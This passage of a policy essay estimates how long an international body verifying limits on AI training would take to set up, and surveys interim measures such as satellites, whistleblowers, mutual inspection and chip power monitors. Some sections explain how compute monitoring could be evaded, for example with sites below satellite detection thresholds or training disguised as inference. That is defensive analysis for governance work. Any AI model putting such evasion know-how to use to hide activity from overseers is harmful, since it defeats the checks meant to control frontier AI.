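| EU AI Office | 40 months | 24 months to enforcement powers; no formal investigation after 28 | Staggered start dates in the law |
| UNMOVIC | Replaced UNSCOM | 35 months | Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors |
| OPCW | 8 years 9 months | 4 years 4 months | Waiting for 65 ratifications |
| IAEA | 2 years 10 months | 5 years 4 months | Political opposition and little to inspect |
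| Test-ban treaty organisation | Under 3 years | Sensors work; no on-site inspection after 30 years | Missing ratifications |

Eight of the ten bodies have inspected something or published a result, and they took a median of 19 months to do so after getting a legal basis. Apart from UNMOVIC, the bodies that answered to one government or to the Security Council took between 2 and 25 months, while the two that needed dozens of countries to ratify a treaty took more than four years each.

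First visits also depend on routine arrangements that governments neglect. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 51 of its 193 members had not said where inspectors should enter their country, 28 years after the convention took effect. The update also found that 107 members had provided no information on radio frequencies for inspection teams.

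### A thousand inspectors

Staffing time depends on how many people the job takes. Suppose the continuing access in MIRI's draft treaty means one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at every large AI data centre, day and night.

A year has 8,760 hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks covers 1,760 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes five people. Staffing two posts at each of N sites takes 10 × N people.

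In late November 2026 the research group Epoch AI covered 99 large AI data centres, so N = 99 gives 990 inspectors. In October 2022 the IAEA had about 275 inspectors whom it regularly sent to sites, and heise online more recently counted 350. The OPCW (2024) planned for 103 inspection-team posts in 2025. The AI inspectorate would need about 2.6 times as many inspectors as the IAEA and OPCW together, or 2.2 times as many using the higher IAEA count.

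The body would also need staff who never visit a site. The IAEA's safeguards department had about 870 staff, with roughly two other employees for each regularly deployed inspector. At the same ratio, a body with 990 inspectors would need about 3,100 staff in total.

Ten people per site is a low estimate. The United States kept up to 30 at Votkinsk, where they only had to watch a missile factory's gates. If both countries sent teams of 30 to all 99 data centres, they would need 5,940 people. But a bilateral deal might need only the foreign inspectors at each site, which would halve the estimate of 990.

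N is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 sites, all American, so much of the growth to 99 comes from better coverage. Most of the 99 are still in the United States, and a treaty with China would surely add more sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a separate database of over 500 clusters and supercomputers. Some of them may share a building, but 500 separate sites would need 5,000 inspectors.

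Occasional visits, like those of the IAEA, would need far fewer people, but a training run could start and finish between them. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100s, enough on paper to perform 10^24 FLOP in about eleven minutes. No real training run would use so many chips that efficiently, but even at a hundredth of that efficiency, a run of that size would take less than a day.

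The pay gap with AI companies makes recruiting harder. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, offers a two-year contract at about $8,727 a month, or $105,000 a year. Applicants need an advanced degree and at least five years' experience, or a longer record instead. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put a senior engineer's pay at a frontier AI company at $500,000 to $3 million a year, about 5 to 29 times as much.

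Most of the 990 would not need to be such engineers, because a soldier can check that a seal is intact. If one in ten had to understand training code, and those 99 earned $3 million each while the rest earned the OPCW's rate, the payroll would be about $390 million a year. That is several times the OPCW's entire 2026 budget of €82.9 million (OPCW, 2025), but less than 0.4% of what Epoch AI expects a single Microsoft data centre to cost.

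The AI industry could easily pay for its inspectors, perhaps through a levy. Governments probably couldn't fund them through an ordinary international budget, since even the OPCW has 32 members behind on their dues. Recruiting 99 specialists would also take a large share of the few hundred people who now evaluate frontier AI independently.

### Three cases

The estimates below are in months. They combine measured intervals with a few guesses.

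| Part | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis (L) | 3 | 36 | 108 |
| Rules (R) | 9 | 20 | 51 |
| Staff (S) | 6 | 15 | 43 |
| Instruments (I) | 0 | 24 | 60 |
| Declarations and first visits (D) | 4 | 8 | 36 |
| **Setup time** | **16** | **68** | **204** |
| Finished, if work on an agreement began in December 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 | December 2043 |

The fast case assumes two frightened governments and a crude rule that certain chips stay off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) treats such a rule as a last resort for states that do not trust the monitoring devices. The only instruments needed are power meters, so I is close to zero.

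The three months for the legal basis are a guess. That is three times as long as the Security Council took for UNSCOM's, because the United States and China, unlike Iraq in 1991, have not just lost a war. The IAEA took nine months to write the rules for the NPT, its fastest such effort. The six months for staffing assume that the armed forces lend people, as they did to OSIA. The four months for declarations come from MIRI's 120-day deadline.

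The middle case assumes normal politics and a rule that allows chips to be used for answering queries and training small models. The legal basis takes 36 months, which is between the 34 months the IAEA's statute took and the 40 months the EU's AI Act took. The rules take 20 months, the same as the IAEA's first set, which faced opposition. The instruments take 24 months, which is Scher and Thiergart's estimate for one version of a secure processor.

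The staffing figure for the middle case comes from the OPCW. One of its job advertisements closed on 22 February 2026 and gave an expected start date of 17 August, so hiring would take about six months. The OPCW's first inspectors took a 20-week course in a class of 135. Eight classes of that size would be enough to train 990 people, and running four at a time would take 40 weeks. The eight months for declarations and visits is the time the OPCW took to get declarations from 73 of its 105 members.

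The slow case uses the worst plausible figure for every part. START took nine years to negotiate, and the OPCW's preparatory staff had 51 months. The eight classes run one after another, the instruments take five years, which is the Oxford Martin School's figure, and some declarations arrive three years late, as the American chemical industry's did.

Few projects go wrong in every way at once, so 17 years is pessimistic. But the middle case looks optimistic for a worldwide treaty. The IAEA's first inspection came eight years and two months after Eisenhower's speech, and the OPCW's came 13 years and two months after the American draft treaty. Five or six years seems about right for an agreement that starts with a handful of countries.

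None of the three totals includes the time to find hidden chips. The OPCW had evidence of undeclared nerve agents 15 months after reaching Syria, and the IAEA challenged North Korea 19 months after its experience in Iraq showed that it had to look for secret work. If a rule depends on finding hidden sites, an AI body would need at least that much longer, which moves the fast case to the second half of 2029.

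Governments could save time by starting the three jobs during the negotiations, as the OPCW's members did while they waited for ratifications. The setup time then falls to max(L, R, S, I) + D. The middle case drops from 68 months to 44 and the slow case from 204 to 144, but the saving in the fast case is only three months. Halving the instruments' development time alone would save only four months in the middle case, because the rules would then take the longest.

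### Against the proposals' deadlines

The timetable in MIRI's draft, from inspectors on the first day to chip registers by day 120, covers only D. Without early preparation, the work that remains once the legal basis is in place takes 13 months in the fast case and 32 in the middle one. In the middle case, 24 months of work could be done during the 36 months of negotiation, but governments would have to pay for inspectors and devices before they knew whether there would be a treaty. The OPCW's members were reluctant to pay even after signing theirs.

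The White House accord gave companies 93 days from signing to hire their auditors. Only UNSCOM started work faster. The deadline is feasible because the companies are hiring existing firms, but a board to check those auditors would be a new body. If Congress created one in January 2027 and it moved as fast as the US audit oversight board did, it would publish its first reports in February 2029.

The FRONTIER Act has the most realistic schedule because its earliest verifier reports would come about 27 months after enactment, close to the 25 months that the audit board took.

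Britain's prime minister wants an agreement in 2027. If governments signed it at the end of that year and only then began to build the body, inspectors would finish their first visits in January 2029 in the fast case and August 2030 in the middle case.

### Against the pace of AI

If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP must fall as follows to keep restricting the same capabilities:

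limit after t years = 10^24 / 3^t

It reaches 10^22 when 3^t = 100, so

t = ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.61 / 1.10 ≈ 4.2 years.

In MIRI's draft, monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 116 days. After 4.2 years, the ban would have to start at that same level. Setting up the verification body takes 5.7 years in the middle case, and by then the limit would have to be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which one H100 could reach in 23 days.

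The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study, and newer estimates are mostly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares models of similar ability and gets a median of about tenfold, with results from twofold to 400-fold, but it calls the method quite unreliable. The newest range, which Barnett compiled from other researchers' estimates in August 2026, is threefold to sixtyfold. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft, but the argument doesn't depend on the top of that range.

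| Fall in compute needed per year | Years until the limit must be 10^22 | Limit needed after 16 months (fast case) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 9.2 × 10^22 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 4.3 × 10^21 |

If the limit falls threefold a year, a body that starts in 16 months can still do most of its intended job. If it falls tenfold a year, it would drop by a factor of more than 20 before the inspectors finished their first round. The dollar cost of reaching the limit falls even faster than the limit itself, because hardware delivers about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite.

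A compute cap might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress came from growing compute budgets. Two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scales, so developers who could not scale up might find fewer such gains. That would help a treaty already in force, but the slowdown would begin only with the cap, after the verification body had been set up.

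A second measure is what models can do, whatever they cost to train. METR (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length is measured by how many hours skilled humans need, and public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in the nine months that the fast case allows for writing rules. After 16 months it would be about 22 times as long, or roughly 15 working weeks.

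Extending that curve to the end of the middle case gives a growth factor of nearly half a million, which isn't a reliable projection. But even a much slower trend would make a rulebook hard to keep current. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put AI's cycle of change at 6 to 24 months, while the inspection procedures that the OPCW began with in 1997 largely still work. On their figures, AI would go through three to eleven cycles before a body on the middle schedule finished its first visits, so its inspectors would have to keep rewriting their tests from the start.

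### How far to trust the estimate

The sample of ten bodies is small, and it is biased because most of them opened. Six years of negotiations over an inspectorate for the Biological Weapons Convention produced no body to include in the table, and the test-ban treaty's inspectors are still waiting for the treaty to enter into force. A complete slow-case estimate would include a substantial chance that the body is never created.

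Politics caused most of the long delays, so the historical figures overstate how long the work takes. The OPCW's hiring time and 20-week course add up to 316 days, and its first inspection began 33 days after its treaty took effect, for a total of just under a year. An AI body with an agreed rulebook and no need for new instruments could plausibly start in the same time. Its negotiation would still involve politics, however, and the disputes over secrecy that slowed the IAEA would be at least as bitter over model weights.

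A crisis might shorten the setup time. Baker and colleagues point to the responses to the 11 September attacks and the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a grave enough threat can bring quick cooperation, even between rivals. If a crisis cut the legal stage of the middle case from 36 months to 3, the total would fall to 35 months, ending in November 2029. The other stages would remain, because governments would still have to train inspectors. The Soviet Union was backing IAEA safeguards within eight months of the missile crisis, but the NPT took effect more than seven years after it.

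The crisis could also come too late. Barnett argues that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. Training may take 10,000 chips or more, but the finished model can run on a few chips, and other countries could probably never confirm that every copy was gone. Having ten inspectors for each large data centre would not help them control copies on small machines.

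AI tools could do part of the inspecting, and verification bodies have started to try them. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes SGAi, a project that looks for ways AI could make safeguards more efficient. The agency needs the help because its workload is growing, its budgets are strained and it relies heavily on voluntary contributions for new tools. By its own figures, the number of inspectors rose from 250 to about 275 while the number of facilities under safeguards rose from over 900 to more than 1,300.

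If cameras and software covered nights and weekends at data centres, and each country kept one inspector per site during ordinary working hours, the 99 sites would need 198 people instead of 990. Software that read training code could also let the few specialists review much more of it. Both governments would have to trust the model reading the code, though, and the best models come from the companies under inspection. Scher and Thiergart also warn that automated research could further speed up gains in training efficiency, which would bring the limit down sooner.

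Under the formula, hiring fewer inspectors would not shorten the middle case, because staffing takes 15 months, less than the 24 months for the instruments. AI would also have to speed up work on the instruments and the rules. Even if it made staffing, instruments and rules instant, negotiation, declarations and first visits would still take 44 months.

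## What can be used before the body exists

On the middle estimate, AI inspectors would finish their first visits in August 2032. Until then, governments would have to rely on satellites and spies, employees who talk, each other's officials, the off switch, and laws that require companies to report. None of these requires a new organisation, and some are already in use.

### Satellites and spies

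Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, so the United States and China could both start looking immediately. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre must be to blend in with other buildings. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 MW, and removing that much heat requires cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a 2,000-square-metre building. A thousand chips need only cooling units like those at hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. A satellite-image classifier cited in the paper detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

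How much this matters depends on the limit on training compute. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above 10^27 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would take more than three years to reach that limit, so anyone trying to break it sooner would need a larger site, which satellites can probably detect. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a site with 9,000 chips, just too small for satellites to detect, could finish a forbidden run in 31 hours.

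These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a government is, they think no one could fully rule out a hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger sites in that range would be hard to conceal. Sales records and spies can fill some of the gaps. By a count they use, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have been traced to the companies that own them, but only 15% of the total have been traced to specific buildings. Even after more tracing, they expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

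Satellites can't replace checks on what the chips are doing, and intelligence is hard to share. A country may have to expose a source to convince others, and countries without satellites have to take its word. The IAEA made more progress with North Korea because it could compare American satellite photographs with its own laboratory results.

### Employees who talk

Whistleblower programmes can reveal nearly any violation, including a hidden cluster or a false log, because somebody usually knows about it. Baker and colleagues class them as ready to use, and a government could protect AI company staff with an ordinary law. Protecting people who report on their own government is harder. The draft by Scher and colleagues would void secrecy agreements, shield relatives from retaliation and offer asylum. Similarly, a 1949 law lets the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year with their families,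 and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to Soviet weapons scientists. The drafters also mention cash rewards, but warn that these might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person in the project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 people would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 people would have less than a 10% chance. A government that picked loyal staff and threatened their families could make both figures much lower.

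Interviews require someone with the right to ask questions, and a government could give itself that right over domestic companies fairly quickly. Scher and colleagues rate interviews as very useful for finding most clusters in one's own country, but only somewhat useful for foreign inspectors, who might be limited to spot checks. Inspectors in Iraq could question officials, but still waited almost four years for the country to admit that it had an offensive biological programme.

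A lack of reports from staff doesn't prove that their employer is complying. Employees can expose a violation, but an honest government would still need instruments and access to show that it is complying.

### Rival officials and the off switch

The quickest way to get foreign inspectors on site is for rivals to inspect each other, as American and Soviet officers did in 1988. Borrowed officers could be counting chips and checking seals about six months after an order. Belfield suggests a smaller inspection that would protect trade secrets better, though it would have to wait until remote monitors are installed. Inspectors would open a few randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitors. If someone had tampered with 100 of a site's 2,000 racks, opening 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

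Mutual inspection can't replace an international body for countries that trust neither inspector, and the Alva Myrdal Centre expects a multilateral AI treaty to need a hybrid of the existing models. Mutual inspection also needs two willing governments. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on a dialogue about AI and a channel for incidents. Within days Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

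If the two governments did let inspectors in, checking that chips are off would be far easier than checking what they compute. A November 2026 test in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) shows why. Researchers built a monitor that compares the current a chip draws with a reference for the jobs its owner has declared. When the reference covered every declared job, the monitor caught every kind of disguised training they tried and raised no false alarms while the chip was generating text.

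When the chip ran non-AI work that was missing from the reference recordings, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Its scores for hidden training, honest training and non-AI work were nearly identical, so an alarm meant only that the chip was doing something unfamiliar. One remedy is to require owners to declare every job, so that any undeclared job is a violation. The verifier would still need reference recordings from a period when the owner could not have been training in secret.

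Inspectors can check a complete shutdown without a reference measurement, because the power meter should read close to zero. Koopmanschap and Barten add that once every chip is in a monitored building, the operator can cut the power from a single point, which makes complete shutdown a reliable last resort. A shutdown could start as soon as inspectors arrived, but it is expensive. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 10,000 idle ones cost their owner $175 million a year. Barnett points out that governments would also lose the benefits of running existing models. Confirming that one data centre has shut down provides no evidence about chips elsewhere.

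### Reports with penalties attached

Reporting duties are the easiest substitute for a verification body to start, and California has had one since January 2026. Barnett wants governments to require reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. These duties mostly reveal what a company knows but would rather not publicise. They also create a record, so if an accident follows, a court can compare what the company reported with what its staff knew. A false report can itself be an offence.

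The UN Scientific Advisory Board proposes starting with self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to falsify, because checks built into chips will take a few years. In one scheme it describes, a developer gives notice of a large training run, and the cloud provider confirms the notice before providing the computers. Cloud providers already exist, so they could start checking immediately. The scheme wouldn't work for a developer that owns its data centres, because it would be checking its own notice.

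The board also warns that self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight. Liability, too, is limited because it compensates victims only after the harm, which might exceed the company's assets. No court can make a foreign army pay damages for a secret training run. Barnett accepts that a regime built mainly on liability and company reports would need much less monitoring but provide considerably less assurance.

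### Starting with the largest sites

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty in an appendix and call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The last column here follows from the tasks at each stage.

| Stage | What the governments do | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaders issue a joint declaration, including no first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; research on verification begins | None |
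| 2 | Officials open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on the most consequential AI systems and give notice of major training runs | None, though spies can test the reports |
| 3 | They negotiate the limits and try out ways to check chip use | Small trial teams |
| 4 | The treaty takes effect | All of them |
| 5 and 6 | The world works on making superintelligence safe, then builds it | All of them, while the limits last |

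The stages have no dates. By late 2026 the United States and China had made a small start on the first two through their dialogue and incident channel. The step from the third stage to the fourth is very large, because the treaty needs inspectors at the largest data centres on its first day.

Declaring those data centres early would make the jump smaller. The drafters suggest that states voluntarily disclose their major sites before the treaty binds them, and that companies install the security equipment themselves, so that inspectors only have to check it. The yearly reports in the second stage would include data centres' locations and capacities. This would reveal little new about the biggest commercial sites, since researchers have already found many of them from permits and satellite pictures. Each government could also test the other's honesty by comparing the reports with what it already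 knows about some sites.

Monitoring only large sites has some value even if small ones stay hidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a cheat who does forbidden research on a secret cluster and then wants a large, monitored cluster for the final training. Monitoring large sites matters less under a limit as low as 10^24, which the secret cluster could reach by itself.

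### A preparatory commission for AI

The OPCW's Preparatory Commission did most of its work after governments had signed a treaty. An AI commission could start earlier, based on a joint statement by two presidents, with a few dozen staff and no power over anyone. Fifty people at $250,000 each would cost $12.5 million a year, slightly more than the American centre that tests frontier AI was due to get in 2026.

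A commission could write the inspectors' course and teach the first class. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the nuclear agency's tools for use on AI, which would give the teachers and equipment buyers a place to start. Agreeing on equipment early would matter most, given the dispute at Votkinsk over an X-ray scanner that the INF Treaty had already authorised. The commission could work through such disputes years in advance and collect the reference recordings that a power monitor needs.

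Trial inspections would show whether the verification methods work. The host would declare what a data centre holds, then secretly plant violations, such as an unregistered rack or a training job disguised as customer queries. Inspectors would try to find them, and both sides would publish the results. The OPCW's candidate laboratories took a similar test, and most missed at least one chemical.

Governments have tested verification methods before a treaty was in force. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The body preparing for the nuclear test ban staged a five-week mock inspection in Jordan in 2014.

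There is no public sign that any government held a trial inspection of another's AI data centre in 2025 or 2026. The closest equivalents are private. The startup Lucid Computing has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a government-funded institute that runs real workloads, as described in its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The institute's own team attacks the equipment, following a plan that Lucid doesn't review in advance. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that taps the network of one rack of Nvidia H200s and re-runs the rack's work, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid also offers researchers a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, but its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* doesn't guarantee them any AI chips.

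These accounts come from the developers, and one rack is very different from a hostile data centre. Still, the Lucid arrangement has the right structure, because the attackers report to someone other than the developers and the parties agreed on how to publish the results before testing began.

A network of government AI institutes has published shared practices for automated tests of models, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. These tests don't involve inspecting chips.

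Two recent developments would help a commission get started. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. In November, American, Chinese and other scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how countries can check each other's AI commitments. It calls for research on verification that both countries can trust and says the methods need more testing. Choosing a host could be difficult, though. Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, reports that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI, so if either camp hosted the commission, the other might not take part.

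### Rules first or inspectors first

Proponents of early agreements see the lack of an inspectorate as a reason to start building one. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya calls verification an "orphaned problem" that influential people have noticed but not taken on. Barnett argues that nobody will know in advance when chips have spread too far or a model has become too dangerous to contain, so governments that wait for a clear signal may wait too long.

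Proponents also say that a treaty text creates demand for inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention supports this claim. Its text set out an inspectorate and its powers, and its signatories paid for a laboratory and a training course before it took effect. The text of the Biological Weapons Convention didn't set out an inspectorate, and the convention still has no inspectors. A text probably creates demand only if it names the body and makes members pay for it.

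Building verification capacity first can also make agreements easier to reach. Scher and Thiergart say that good verification methods have prompted agreements in the past, and the Oxford Martin School argues that investment now shapes which agreements become possible. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974 but didn't ratify it at the time, partly because Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions. They ratified it in 1990, after the joint experiment and a new set of checking rules, though warmer relations also helped.

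Critics reply that rules without verification penalise those who comply. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage. The obvious example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States gave up little under that treaty, since President Nixon had already renounced such weapons in 1969, but a country that stopped training frontier models would give up something it badly wants.

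In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. If one army obeys and accepts slower decisions, it has no way to tell whether the other does. The rule may still be worth having before anyone can verify compliance, since both armies have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons.

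The critics' second charge is false assurance, and the case of Iraq supports it. Inspectors there kept reporting that the declared fuel was in place while thousands of people worked on a bomb nearby. But Iraq had inspectors, so the charge applies at least as much to a weak inspectorate, or to the stand-ins, as to a rule with no checker. Koopmanschap and Barten raise the same worry about AI, where a regime that can't find hidden chips monitors only the computing power its members choose to show. The IAEA later began stating whether its conclusion covers a whole country or only its declared material. This is a good partial remedy, and any AI body could do the same from its first report.

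The critics also fear that a premature attempt uses up political will. Talks on biological inspections collapsed in 2001, and members did not agree to work on verification again for more than twenty years. Other efforts recovered sooner, but with much less demanding proposals. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA five years after the first plan for a nuclear authority failed, and California passed an AI law a year after its governor vetoed a stricter one.

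A preparatory commission would require even less, because no company would have to switch anything off and no parliament would have to ratify anything. That would also make it easy to neglect. The OPCW's preparatory commission struggled to collect its dues even after governments had signed a treaty.
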